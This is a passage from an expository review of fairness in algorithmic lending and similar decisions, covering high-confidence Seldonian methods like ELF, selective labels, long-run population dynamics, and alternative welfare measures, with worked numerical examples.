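where "No Solution Found" counts as meeting the constraint. They call an algorithm with this property Seldonian, a term that Philip Thomas and others had introduced in 2019 after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Researchers have since used the idea elsewhere, for example in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which applies it to teams of software agents.

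With δ at 10%, ELF would return a classifier that breaks the constraint for at most 10% of the sets of records it might have received. This is weaker than a guarantee that 90% of the classifiers it returns are fair. If every candidate the search found were slightly harmful, ELF could return up to 10% of them and reject the rest, and the guarantee would still hold even though every returned classifier was harmful.

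A lender can also undo the protection by repeating the test whenever a candidate fails. A harmful candidate with a 10% chance of passing one test has a 52% chance of passing at least one of seven independent tests.

It makes sense to let an algorithm answer "No Solution Found", but the lender still has applicants waiting and will presumably keep using its existing classifier. If that classifier is lowering a group's average score, the harm will continue.

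An algorithm that never returned a classifier would satisfy the guarantee trivially. Weber and colleagues therefore also prove that ELF is consistent, meaning that the probability that it returns a fair classifier approaches 1 as the number of records grows. This requires that similar classifiers perform similarly and that some classifier satisfies the constraint by a margin. The second condition can easily fail. If the existing lender already approves 40% of group A, the rate at which the outcome curve peaks, and τ is set to the result of that policy, no classifier can do better than τ. ELF may then never return a classifier, however many records it has.

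The guarantee itself depends on several assumptions:

- A person's chance of approval depends only on the features the classifier uses. A lender that wanted a separate threshold for each group would have to include group membership among them.
- The same decision has the same effect whichever classifier makes it. This would fail if, say, caseworkers took the new classifier's predictions more seriously than the old one's.
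- The new classifier makes only decisions that the existing one had some chance of making for the same kind of person.
- The records are independent of each other and come from the same population that the new classifier will face.
- The confidence bound is valid, which means a roughly normal average for Student's t or known limits for Hoeffding.

### The foster-care experiment

Weber and colleagues tested ELF with data on young people in US foster care. The classifier predicted whether someone would have a full-time job after leaving care, which might influence who gets extra financial aid. It used five features about work and education from the Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System and the National Youth in Transition Database. The existing classifier was a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that outputs probabilities.

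The experiment had one constraint for White youth and one for Black youth, each with δ at 10%. Each constraint required the group's average later outcome to be at least as good as under the existing classifier.

The experiments compared ELF with ordinary logistic regression and three algorithms that enforce static fairness rules: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality (equal false positive rates), equalised odds (equal true and false positive rates) and a limit on disparate impact (how far selection rates may differ). In 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that broke either constraint. The other algorithms all broke the constraint for Black youth every time and the one for White youth often or always.

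Weber and colleagues also required ELF to reach an accuracy of at least 75%. ELF returned no classifier when it had fewer than 1,000 records, and it returned one in 91% of trials with 4,096 records. Its accuracy with 1,000 records was 83%, compared with over 90% for the competing methods, and the gap narrowed with more records.

The later outcomes in this experiment were synthetic. Weber and colleagues calculated each one as

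later outcome = α · prediction + (1 − α) · random noise

where a positive prediction counts as 1 and a negative one as 0. The noise averaged 2 for White youth and 1 for Black youth, and α was 0.9 in the main experiment. They also redrew the employment labels so that a person's chance of having a job depended on race as well as on the five features.

Under this formula, a group's expected outcome is α times the share of its members who receive a positive prediction, plus a constant. If the existing classifier gave 60% of Black youth a positive prediction, their expected outcome would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, and raising the share to 65% would raise the outcome to 0.685. Because the constant is the same for both classifiers, the constraint only requires the new classifier to give each race positive predictions at least as often as the existing one did, apart from sampling error.

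In such a world, a positive prediction can never hurt anyone. The outcome curve is a straight line sloping upwards, and the best policy for both groups is to label everyone positive. The experiment therefore leaves out the danger of selecting too many people.

The comparison with static rules is also limited as evidence for ELF. The competing algorithms failed because they gave Black youth the positive label less often than the existing classifier did, and nothing in their design prevented this. A much simpler program could have met the constraint by counting positive labels, without any outcome data. The trials are good evidence that ELF's statistical methods work on noisy records, but hardly any evidence that ELF would protect a group from bad loans.

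Weber and colleagues also varied α to see what happens when predictions matter less than everything else in a person's life. At α = 0.1, a given rise in the share of positive labels changes the average outcome a ninth as much as at α = 0.9, and the noise is nine times as large. ELF still never returned an unfair classifier, but it returned a classifier less often, and accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 84%. Real applications may well be closer to α = 0.1, because someone's savings rate two years later depends on wages, rent and health as well as on one lending decision.

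### Lenders with fixed cutoffs

A lender with a fixed cutoff refuses everyone below it, so it never sees how loans to those people would turn out. Reweighting the loans it did make can't supply that information.

If the lender used the weights anyway, it could get a badly wrong answer without any warning. In the five-level example, the profit-maximising lender approves group A only at levels 4 and 5. Suppose it wants to estimate the effect of demographic parity, which extends lending to levels 2 and 3. Its records for those levels contain only refusals. The new policy would never refuse these applicants, so their records get a weight of zero and drop out. If the outcome is the change in score, the estimated gain for group A stays at 8.25 points, when the group's average would actually fall by 5.25.

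ELF avoids this error by excluding any classifier that might make a decision the existing one could not have made. When the existing classifier is a strict cutoff, it is the only one permitted.

Weber and colleagues regard the requirement as easy to meet, because many models, including most neural network classifiers, give every answer some probability. But if a network puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 70%, a lender would normally compare that figure with its cutoff and approve or refuse accordingly, rather than approve the applicant 70% of the time. For importance sampling to work, the lender has to randomise its actual decisions and record the probabilities it used.

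The 312 experimental loans at level 3 would cost the lender in the example about as much as it earns on 62 repaid loans. At level 2, each experimental loan would also lower the borrower's score by 37.5 points on average. The South African lender that worked with Karlan and Zinman limited such losses by randomising only among marginal applicants.

A lender that won't randomise has to make an assumption about the people it refuses. Suppose its loans raise scores by an average of 52.5 points at level 5 and 30 points at level 4, and it assumes that the benefit drops by no more than 25 points from one level to the next. Loans at level 3 would then raise scores by at least 5 points on average, so it is safe to lend at that level. At level 2 they could lower scores by as much as 20 points on average, so the lender should stop at level 3. If it allows for a drop of 35 points per level, it can't rule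 out harm even at level 3, and the only safe choice is to keep the cutoff at level 4.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, develop this approach for rules that involve no randomness. They find every pattern of outcomes that fits both the data and a stated assumption, then choose the rule that does best in the worst of these cases. They apply it to a scoring system in Dane County, Wisconsin, that helps judges decide whether to require cash bail. An earlier experiment there had randomised whether a judge saw the scores, but a fixed formula determined the scores.

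The data covered 1,891 cases, 109 of which involved new violent criminal activity. When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave such crimes little weight, their method could safely relax the rule that flags people as likely to commit one. When they gave them a lot of weight, it kept the existing rule. The data were too noisy to support any change to the system's bail recommendations.

A lender that already uses several cutoffs has more evidence about the effects of its decisions. In a Colombian student loan programme, the test score needed for financial aid differed between the country's departments, or regions. Where one department offered aid at a score that another refused, the first department's students provide some evidence of how the second's would have done with aid. Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*,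 use this evidence on the assumption that differences between departments change only gradually with the score. They consider only cutoffs within the range already in use, because there is no such evidence from any department outside it.

The new cutoffs slightly increased the worst-case estimate of how many students go on to further education, even when the total number eligible stayed the same. The guarantee covers all students together, so enrolment could still fall in some departments. To protect a disadvantaged group, the method would need a separate requirement for that group.

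### When approved and refused applicants differ in ways the records don't show

Some lenders approve a few people at every score, but not at random. A loan officer might approve an applicant because he has a steady job, but leave the job out of the file. Approved applicants will then do better than refused applicants with the same recorded features would have, and the weights will be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how, in credit, this kind of selection makes tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a classifier is for everyone who applies.

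*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 data from the online lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans that year and rejected 337,277 applications, so repayment is known for only about 14% of cases. ELF needs a repayment label for each person to measure accuracy, so the missing labels would be a problem even if the lender could obtain everyone's later credit score.

Mansouri studies the size of a predictor's worst errors, but one of the tools also applies to delayed impact. It limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same features, to a factor that the user must choose. Suppose approved borrowers at level 3 repay 70% of the time, and the odds of repayment for refused applicants at that level could be anywhere from half to twice as high. Their repayment probability is then between 54% and 82%. With the usual score changes, the effect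 of a loan on their average score could range from a 29-point drop to a 35-point rise.

More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. The lender could be sure that loans help these applicants only if it assumed that the odds differ by a factor of less than about 1.17.

New information can help if the lender chooses it well. In tests, Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then revealed about 16% of them. This removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when a formula chose which ones to reveal, and 16% when the choice was random. The approach only works for outcomes that occurred. A lender could look up a refused applicant's later credit score, which would help it estimate the effect of refusal, but it can't look up whether the applicant would have repaid, because the loan was never made.

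*Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) shows how to limit the share of treated people who do not benefit. The limit holds with at least 90% probability, even where the data cannot determine that share exactly.

### Records that are out of date

A two-year outcome can't inform a new classifier until two years after the decision. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the world hasn't changed between when the data was collected and when the classifier is used, and that this assumption is less natural for delayed outcomes than for most machine learning.

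Even a small drop in repayment rates can make a loan harmful on average. If a recession reduced repayment at level 3 from 70% to 65%, a loan there would lower the average score by 3.75 points instead of raising it. If ELF used records from before the recession, it could approve with high confidence a policy that now harms borrowers.

Collecting records over more years reduces the margin of error, but the oldest records are less relevant. Changes in measurement can also distort the results. After the 2020 reporting change raised delinquent student borrowers' scores, almost any lending policy would have seemed to help these borrowers if their new scores were compared with their earlier average.

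### When the baseline is itself an estimate

When a lender sets τ to an average from the historical data, as Weber and colleagues do in the foster-care experiment, ELF treats τ as a known number, although a different sample of people would have given a different average. The proof assumes that the user fixes τ in advance, so the real error rate can exceed δ when τ is estimated.

Suppose the existing classifier approves 20% of 1,000 applicants at level 3 and raises this group's score by 1.5 points on average. A new classifier that refused all of them would do worse, so it should fail. But a refusal leaves the score unchanged, so the estimated change under the new classifier is exactly zero, with no apparent uncertainty. The new classifier therefore passes whenever the estimate of τ is zero or below. With 1,000 people, the probability of this is about 15%, which is more than the 10% the user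 agreed to.

Ignoring the uncertainty in τ can also make ELF too cautious. If the new classifier would approve 60% of these applicants, ELF needs about 3,500 of them in its test to show that the new classifier beats the existing one. About 1,560 would be enough if ELF instead estimated the difference between the two classifiers from the same people, because most of the noise that affects both would cancel.

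*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison. Its method looks for a policy that improves one outcome while keeping others, called guardrails, no worse than they would be under a baseline policy, or worse by at most a permitted percentage. It also uses all the records for both the search and the test instead of dividing them. To allow this, it adds random noise to the search, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the choice, and corrects the margin of error in the test. If no policy passes, it returns the baseline policy.

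They tested the method on data from a randomised trial at a large technology company, which was deciding which users should receive text messages. The guardrails required that user retention not fall and that messaging costs rise by no more than 50%. They had about 13,000 observations for choosing among 2,949 policies. With 12,000 observations, the method found an acceptable policy in 99% of simulations, compared with 34% for the best alternative. The method's advantage depends on effects being small relative to the noise. In an artificial example with stronger effects, it succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard correction that tests every policy at once.

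Cho and colleagues also measured what share of the policies a method recommended were unsafe. For one method that splits the data, as ELF does, this share reached 44% in samples of 500 or fewer, although the intended error rate was 10%. They attribute this to applying a large-sample approximation to small samples. ELF's use of Student's t relies on a similar approximation.

### Guarantees on average, and the search for real outcomes

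In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from a policy known to be safe and work out how far a new one may depart from it. They cap the new policy's probability of each possible decision at a multiple of the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the safe policy approves an applicant 20% of the time and the new one 90%. A cap of 0.5 limits the chance of approval to 0.5 × 20% = 10%. The new policy's 10% chance of refusal stays the same because it is below the limit of 0.5 × 80% = 40%. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives the applicant a 50% chance of approval. A higher cap moves the result away from the safe policy and toward the new one. The method starts with the lowest cap and raises it as long as the risk estimated from the reweighted data, with an allowance for the next unseen case, stays within the user's limit.

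A lender might find this more practical than "No Solution Found", because there is always some policy to use. But the guarantee is weaker than ELF's. It keeps the average risk, taken over the data sets the lender might have collected, within the limit plus a small term that depends on how sensitive the method is to any single record. A lender with an unlucky data set could still end up well above the limit. Prinster and colleagues mention that Seldonian methods can give stronger guarantees but need more assumptions or more caution. Like ELF, their method depends on a stable population, and they recommend recalibrating it if the population starts to shift.

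Their experiments involved answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect for a prediction model, and optimising sequences designed to resemble biological molecules, and none of these tasks had a delayed social outcome.

Few methods address delayed impact directly, and Gohar and colleagues name only a couple that reduce it, including ELF. Several related studies have used real outcomes, such as enrolment among Colombian students, new offences among people awaiting trial and retention among users of a technology company, but their guarantees apply to the whole population rather than to a disadvantaged group.

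Guo and colleagues' work on prescription reminders comes closer, because it limits the gap between men and women. But collecting a prescription is an immediate response to a message, whereas delayed impact concerns a person's condition months or years later. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have used real delayed outcomes to test a high-confidence method for protecting a particular group's later condition.

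## Does the effect of one round hold over many?

The effect of one round often does not hold over many. The change a policy causes in its first round can grow, reverse or have no influence on where a group ends up. After that round, the lender faces a population it has already altered. The long-term result depends on whether refused people get another chance, how often the best borrowers default and how people respond to the policy.

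### The same threshold, round after round

Suppose the score levels in the five-level example are 75 points apart. A repayment then moves a borrower up one level and a default moves them down two, but nobody can go above level 5 or below level 1. The lender keeps the same threshold in every round, and people it refuses stay at the same level. The table shows the change in group A's average score for two thresholds and two assumptions about the best borrowers.

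| Who gets a loan | Level 5 always repays: after one round | Level 5 always repays: eventually | Level 5 repays 90% of the time: after one round | Level 5 repays 90% of the time: eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 4 and 5 (the profit-maximising rule) | +3.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −24 |
| Levels 3 to 5 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +3.0 | −72 |

If people at level 5 always repay, the gains from lending to people at level 3 compound. Most of those borrowers reach level 4, and most of those who do go on to level 5 and stay there.

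If people at level 5 default 10% of the time, each of them eventually defaults, and every borrower ends up stuck below the lender's threshold. When the lender gives loans to levels 3 to 5, group A's average rises for two rounds, peaks 4.7 points above its starting value and is below that value after four rounds. Improvement in one round therefore does not guarantee a good long-run outcome, and the threshold with the larger first-round gain does more harm in the long run.

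The reversal is this severe because people who are refused never recover in the model. In reality, a delinquency disappears from a credit report after seven years, so many of them would get another chance.

A group's average score can also fall in the first round and still rise over several. Suppose 60% of applicants repay their first loan. Those who repay have a 95% chance of repaying their next loan, and those who default get no more loans. With the usual score changes, the first loan lowers the average score by 15 points. The second raises it by 63.75 points among the 60% who receive it, or 38.25 points across all applicants. After two rounds, the average score is 23.25 points higher than at the start.

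A regulator could apply the no-decline test in every round, which would keep the average score from falling. But a borrower with the highest possible score can only lose points. In the example with loans to levels 3 to 5 and some defaults at the top, about 26 of every 100 people in group A are at level 5 after two rounds. In round three, the most profitable way to pass the test would be to lend to only about two of them.

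### Early models: traps, equilibria and a misleading average

Some of the first work on long-run effects was about hiring. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models workers who pass through a temporary labour market before entering a permanent one. Employers judge workers partly by their group's reputation, which depends on how earlier members performed. Members of a group with a poor reputation have less reason to invest in skills, so the reputation can become self-fulfilling.

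Hu and Chen required demographic parity in the temporary market only. This raised the disadvantaged group's reputation enough for the permanent market to reach an equal outcome without further intervention. Without the requirement, the groups could remain unequal indefinitely, even though another outcome would have left some people better off and nobody worse off. In the follow-up, *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017), they argued that treating hiring as a classification problem ignores how hiring affects workers' incentives.

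Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, found that permanent demographic parity has less predictable effects. In some cases an unconstrained institution makes the groups equal on its own, and imposing demographic parity can then break that equality. In cases they consider more realistic, an unconstrained institution never makes the groups equal. Demographic parity may then equalise them, but possibly at a lower level of qualification. They also found cases in which the constraint increased the institution's long-run utility.

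"Fairness Is Not Static", a 2020 paper from a team at Google, extended the lending model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds. According to a summary in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), a lender that equalised true positive rates in every round harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a profit-maximising lender did not.

The Google team also found that equal opportunity can hold in each year but fail over the years combined, which Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes as an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose a lender approves 50% of the people who would repay in year one and 80% in year two, in both groups. If group A has 100 people who would repay in the first year and 300 in the second, the lender approves 290 of 400, or 72.5%. If group B has 300 and then 100, the lender approves 230 of 400, or 57.5%.

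Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied where repeated decisions lead. In their model each person is either qualified or not, and the institution sees only features that hint at which. After each decision people may gain or lose their qualification. Write Q for the qualified share of a group, G₁ for the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and G₀ for the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Then

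Q in the next round = (1 − Q) · G₀ + Q · G₁

The policy affects G₀ and G₁ because being accepted or refused changes people's chances of being qualified later. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is at least one equilibrium, where Q stays constant in both groups, if the institution's thresholds change smoothly with the groups' qualification rates and no transition is certain or impossible. If G₀ and G₁ are fixed, the equilibrium value of Q is G₀ / (1 − G₁ + G₀).

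Acceptance can work in either direction. It may give people resources and encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it may make them complacent, the "lack of motivation" effect. Suppose that with a leg-up a qualified person stays qualified 90% of the time after acceptance and 70% after refusal, while an unqualified person becomes qualified 40% and 10% of the time. For lack of motivation, swap the figures for acceptance and refusal. The long-run qualified share is then:

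| | Accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified | Accepts 90% of the qualified and 40% of the unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 53% | 65% |
| Lack of motivation | 57% | 50% |

A fairness rule that makes the institution more lenient towards a group therefore helps that group in the first case and harms it in the second. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, the team advises combining fairness rules with measures against complacency when complacency is the dominant effect.

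With these fixed rates, a group reaches the same equilibrium whatever share of it is qualified at the start, so the first round has no lasting effect. If 80% of a group is qualified at the start and acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later, the share falls in the first round under both policies. The lenient policy is still much better for the group, because the share settles at 65%, compared with 53% under the other policy.

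### Can a patient lender close the gap cheaply?

Jabbari and Wang compare the price of fairness in one round with the price over many rounds. They define this price as the worst-case cost to a lender of limiting the gap between two groups' average scores.

Their one-round example can be reconstructed with two groups of equal size that start with almost the same average score. Everyone in B is sure to repay, while everyone in A is exactly at the lender's break-even point. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and raises the borrower's score by 1 point. A default costs the lender 1.1 and lowers the score by 1 point. The break-even repayment chance is 52%, so a loan to someone in A raises their score by only about 0.05 points on average. All the lender's profit comes from loans to B, but those loans widen the gap between the groups' average scores. If that gap may be at most 0.1 points, the lender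 can approve only about 15% of B and loses 85% of its profit. With a stricter limit and a default cost closer to 1, the share of profit lost approaches 100%.

Jabbari and Wang get the same result for groups with nearly identical distributions by giving almost everyone in both groups a score too low for a loan. The groups then differ only among the few people who can get one.

These are worst cases. The example requires the chance of repayment to jump from 52% to 100% between two almost equal scores, which does not happen with ordinary credit scores.

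Over many rounds, applicants who are profitable and improving drift towards the maximum score, and so do investment candidates if the lender accepts the early losses. Jabbari and Wang assume that a rational lender never selects applicants who are unprofitable and degrading, so those applicants' scores don't change. They also assume that there are no extractive candidates, whose scores would fall while the lender profited.

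Under their investment policy, the lender makes loans to both of the improving kinds and, in one version, stops lending to anyone who defaults. The early losses are temporary, and the later profits continue for as long as the lender operates. In the five-level example, if people at level 5 always repay, extending loans to level 3 costs the lender 4 units of profit per 100 members of group A in the first round. By the end of the third round, its total profit is 58 units, compared with 48 under the profit-maximising rule.

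Jabbari and Wang prove that, with at least 99% probability, the investment policy eventually narrows the gap between the groups. They also prove that the price of fairness becomes small if the limit isn't too strict. However, the printed proof leaves out the share of each group that the lender never selects. It assumes that the people who reach the maximum score add the same amount to both groups' averages, which is true only if they make up the same share of both groups.

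Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and that 60% of group A and 10% of group B have a score of 20, too low for a loan to help. Everyone else has a score of 80 and almost always repays. The averages are 44 and 74, a gap of 30. Once everyone with a score of 80 has reached 100, the averages are 52 and 92. Both groups have improved, but the gap has grown to 40, so the investment policy would break a regulator's limit of 30. The results that the gap narrows and that the price is low both need an added condition, such as both groups having the same share of people whom the lender never selects.

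The other assumptions are also demanding:

- Everyone the lender selects must be very unlikely to default. With scores from 0 to 100, and group B ahead by 10 points because of people worth lending to, the permitted chance of default could be about 1%. Someone that reliable is unprofitable only if a default costs at least 99 times what a repaid loan earns, so an ordinary lender would have no investment candidates.
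- People with the maximum score must never default. The five-level example shows how much depends on this.
- A second version of the policy relaxes these requirements but makes several loans to each person before updating their score. With the score changes in Jabbari and Wang's baseline simulation and 100 rounds, the theorem calls for about 370 loans per person per round.

Over a long horizon, it may also be rational to lend to people who are unprofitable and whose level is expected to fall. In the five-level example, if level 5 always repays, a lender that kept lending to everyone would eventually bring the whole group to level 5. Someone starting at level 1 would take about 18 rounds on average and cost the lender about 24 units before becoming reliably profitable. A lender with unlimited patience would accept this, but a real one would not. The low price of fairness assumes the same patience,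 because any early loss becomes a negligible share of total profit only over enough rounds.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. Their investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the alternatives, including one that maximised each round's profit and one that forced the expected gap to zero every round. The repayment probabilities did not satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so the result does not depend entirely on those assumptions.

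But the baseline values printed for the artificial data don't fit the assumption that there are no extractive candidates. If a loan is repaid, the lender gains 2 and the borrower's score rises by 2 points. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses 2 and the score falls by 14 points. The lender therefore breaks even at a repayment chance of 50% and the borrower at 87.5%. At a score of 70, the disadvantaged group's starting average, a loan lowers the borrower's score by an average of 2.8 points. If the simulation used these values, the investment policy did well partly by withholding harmful loans that the short-sighted lender made.

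### Groups that start out equal

In most of these models, one group starts behind. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows that initially identical groups can also diverge under a rule that treats them the same.

In their model, each generation contains high and low types, and a college with limited places admits high types first. Within each type, it admits the same share of both groups. A person who attends college is very likely to have a high-type successor. A high type who doesn't attend is much less likely to have one, and a low type who doesn't attend always has a low-type successor.

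If college has room for 30% of the population and succeeds 90% of the time, each group settles on average at 27% high types. Chance sometimes pushes the groups apart, especially when they are small and places are scarce. With places for 10% of the population and about ten people per group, one group can at some point contain nearly all the high types. The gap eventually closes, but more slowly when college is more effective, because the leading group then keeps its advantage more reliably.

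Pokharel and colleagues then add a small advantage for whichever group is ahead. Its members who miss out on college get an extra chance of becoming or remaining high types, perhaps because successful acquaintances help them find work. This makes the gap permanent. If the extra chance is 3 percentage points, and high types who are refused a place would otherwise always become low types, the equations predict about 35% high types in the leading group and about 20% in the other. At 15 points, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places.

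In this setting, long-run equality requires continued monitoring because random differences keep appearing after the groups become equal. A small group's average could also rise or fall in one round by chance alone, so one round is weak evidence about the policy.

### Learning a policy when the rules of change are unknown

The theoretical results so far depend on known dynamics, meaning rules the modellers wrote down for how people change. Creager and colleagues observe that each paper in this field typically proposes its own rules for one setting, such as lending or hiring. Jabbari and Wang's lender has to know the expected score change at each score to find investment candidates. The algorithm by Wen, Bastani and Topcu that enforces equal average outcomes over long sequences also relies on a model of the dynamics.

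Reinforcement learning can work without one. A program tries out decisions, observes the results and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over many rounds. In lending, however, the program gets repayment data only for the applicants it approves, a problem researchers call selective labels.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), who also studied dominated fairness weights on credit data, show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a program can look fair when checked only on the applicants it accepts, yet be unfair to the population as a whole. This check is useless for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among applicants who would repay, because among accepted applicants that rate is 100% in both groups.

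The obvious remedy is to predict the missing labels, but errors in the predictions distort the comparison. If the program compares the shares of each group that can repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r_B · e_B − r_A · e_A)

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the amount by which the predictor overestimates repayment among those people. Suppose it overestimates by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the lender refuses 70% of A and 30% of B. The distortion is 3 − 7 = −4 points, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 6. A program rewarded for a small measured gap could learn to exploit this error by refusing more people in A.

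Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, SELLF, limits both the measured gap and an estimate of the distortion, and approves some applicants it is uncertain about to learn about them. In simulated lending, SELLF kept the average difference in true positive rates at 0.03, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for algorithms that used only accepted applicants' labels. A lender that started with 1,000 units of money ended with about 1,246 under SELLF and 1,625 under an algorithm optimized only for profit. In a school admission simulation, no algorithm brought the gap in qualification below the target of 0.05, though the disadvantaged group's qualification rate rose under every algorithm and rose most under SELLF.

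SELLF trained on 500,000 simulated decisions, many of them experimental. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by deploying a policy may be infeasible where decisions have serious consequences, and they leave learning from past records to future work. The method also assumes that the rules of change stay the same and that anyone the lender might refuse had some chance of being accepted earlier.

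In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) examine where a gap between groups comes from. They add up each group's gain in qualification over many rounds and compare three totals. The first is the gain under the policy, and the second is the gain if the institution never approved anyone. For the third, people move through the rounds as they would under the policy, but each round's gain is what they would have got after a refusal.

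The following invented figures show the calculation:

| | Group B | Group A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain under the policy | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Direct effect of approvals in each round (policy minus hypothetical) | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Indirect effect, through where earlier decisions have left people (hypothetical minus no approvals) | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Gain if the institution approved nobody | 6 | 4 | 2 |

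There is no indirect effect in a single round because no earlier decisions have changed anyone's situation, so a one-round constraint cannot detect it. When Lear and Zhang trained a lending program to reduce the total gap, the direct part of the gap changed more than the indirect part. They also added a penalty that applied when people in different groups who would benefit equally from a loan had different chances of getting one. This reduced the direct part further but tended to lower the lender's profit.

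The programs in these studies learn the dynamics from experience in simulators whose rules researchers wrote. The results show that a program can learn such rules, but not that the rules describe real borrowers.

### When people respond to the policy

People may also stop applying if they expect a refusal. This would be an example of performative prediction, in which using a predictive model changes the behaviour it predicts. Palit and colleagues built a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using census-based data in which the men start out wealthier. In the simulator, a group applies more often when it is wealthier and when the lender has recently approved more of its members.

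They trained lenders that anticipate this response and compared several fairness goals. One lender sought equal true positive rates for men and women, and another sought equal average wealth:

| Lender's goal | Final wealth gap | Total profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | 47 | 4.91 |

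The second lender quickly met its goal and then behaved almost like the first. Equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants did little for women because men applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. The third lender couldn't meet its goal while the wealth gap persisted, so the penalty kept affecting its decisions.

Anticipating the response mattered too. A lender that had the same penalty for the wealth gap but ignored the response overcorrected, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

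Palit and colleagues conclude that penalizing the wealth gap avoids the harm that Liu and colleagues described. Their simulator cannot establish this, because a default in it never reduces the borrower's wealth, so lending to too many people cannot harm the group. The experiment does show that treating applicants equally can leave a group behind when its members apply less.

*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* describes another lending simulation, in which applicants belong to a social network and can opt out if they think the bank is unfair. A fairness rule based on causal relationships kept participation balanced between the groups and led to less long-term unfairness.

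If people drop out, a lender's measure of delayed impact depends on whom it counts. In Palit and colleagues' simulation, the lender that equalised true positive rates reached 5% to 7% of women in every 200 lending rounds at its early peak, but eventually only 1.8%. A lender that tracked only its current applicants would have seen equal treatment throughout.

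## Is a higher average score the right thing to require?

A rising average score is good evidence that lending has helped a group, but a poor definition of help. Some objections to this definition would disappear if regulators measured something better, but others apply to any rule that judges a lender by what later happens to borrowers.

Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, suggest a way to tell the two kinds apart. They ask designers of a fairness rule to state their ethical goal, a formal measure for it, and a model of how decisions affect that measure. In their reading of the 2018 paper, the goal is the long-term well-being of disadvantaged groups, the measure is the average score, and the model is Δ(x). A critic can therefore accept the goal but reject the average score as a measure of it.

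### People whom the average hides

A group's average score can rise even when nearly half its members end up much worse off. According to New York Fed figures, borrowers with scores below 620 lose about 87 points when they fall seriously behind. If repayment adds 75 points, and 55 of 100 such borrowers repay while 45 default, the average rises by about 2 points.

Any lender that takes risks will hurt some borrowers, but an average at least includes every loss in full. A median can be unaffected by the losses of almost half the group, and a measure based only on the worst-hit tenth favours lending to nobody.

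Welfare economists have a family of measures that fall between the average and the position of the worst-off person. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) uses power means, which for n people with outcomes y₁ to yₙ take the form

M = [ (y₁^q + … + yₙ^q) / n ]^(1/q)

At q = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of q give more weight to people who have less, and in the limit only the worst-off person counts. Suppose one policy leaves each of five people with savings of $3,000, and another leaves four with $4,000 and one with $1,000. The second has the higher average, $3,400. At q = −1 it scores $2,500 and the first still scores $3,000, so the first ranks higher. The formula requires outcomes that aren't negative, so a lender would apply it to people's later savings or scores rather than to changes in them.

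In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues justify measures of this type with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose a rule without knowing whose place they will occupy. Someone who dislikes risk would then accept a lower average to avoid a very bad outcome. Heidari and colleagues built such measures into a classifier's training and found that requiring a minimum level of welfare often limits inequality between individuals too, but makes the classifier somewhat less accurate.

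A regulator could also cap the share of people harmed by loans. In the basic model this share is easy to calculate, because everyone who defaults is worse off for having borrowed. Outside the model, the regulator would have to know how each borrower would have fared without the loan. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that data can usually only narrow the share harmed to a range.

Suppose an experiment finds that 70% of approved applicants are solvent a year later, compared with 60% of refused ones. The share harmed by the loans could be anywhere from zero, if they rescued 10%, to 30%, if they rescued 40%. Splitting the applicants into groups can narrow this range. If loans raise solvency from 40% to 90% in the half with little existing debt and lower it from 80% to 50% in the other half, they must have harmed at least 15% of all applicants. According to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via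 Partitioning* (2025), even a randomised trial gives an exact figure for the share harmed only if the recorded features perfectly predict how people fare with the treatment, or how they fare without it. A cautious regulator could apply its cap on harm to the top of the range.

Using a better measure can therefore answer the objection to averages, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give a poor borrower's loss relative to a richer borrower's gain.

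### Does a higher score make people better off?

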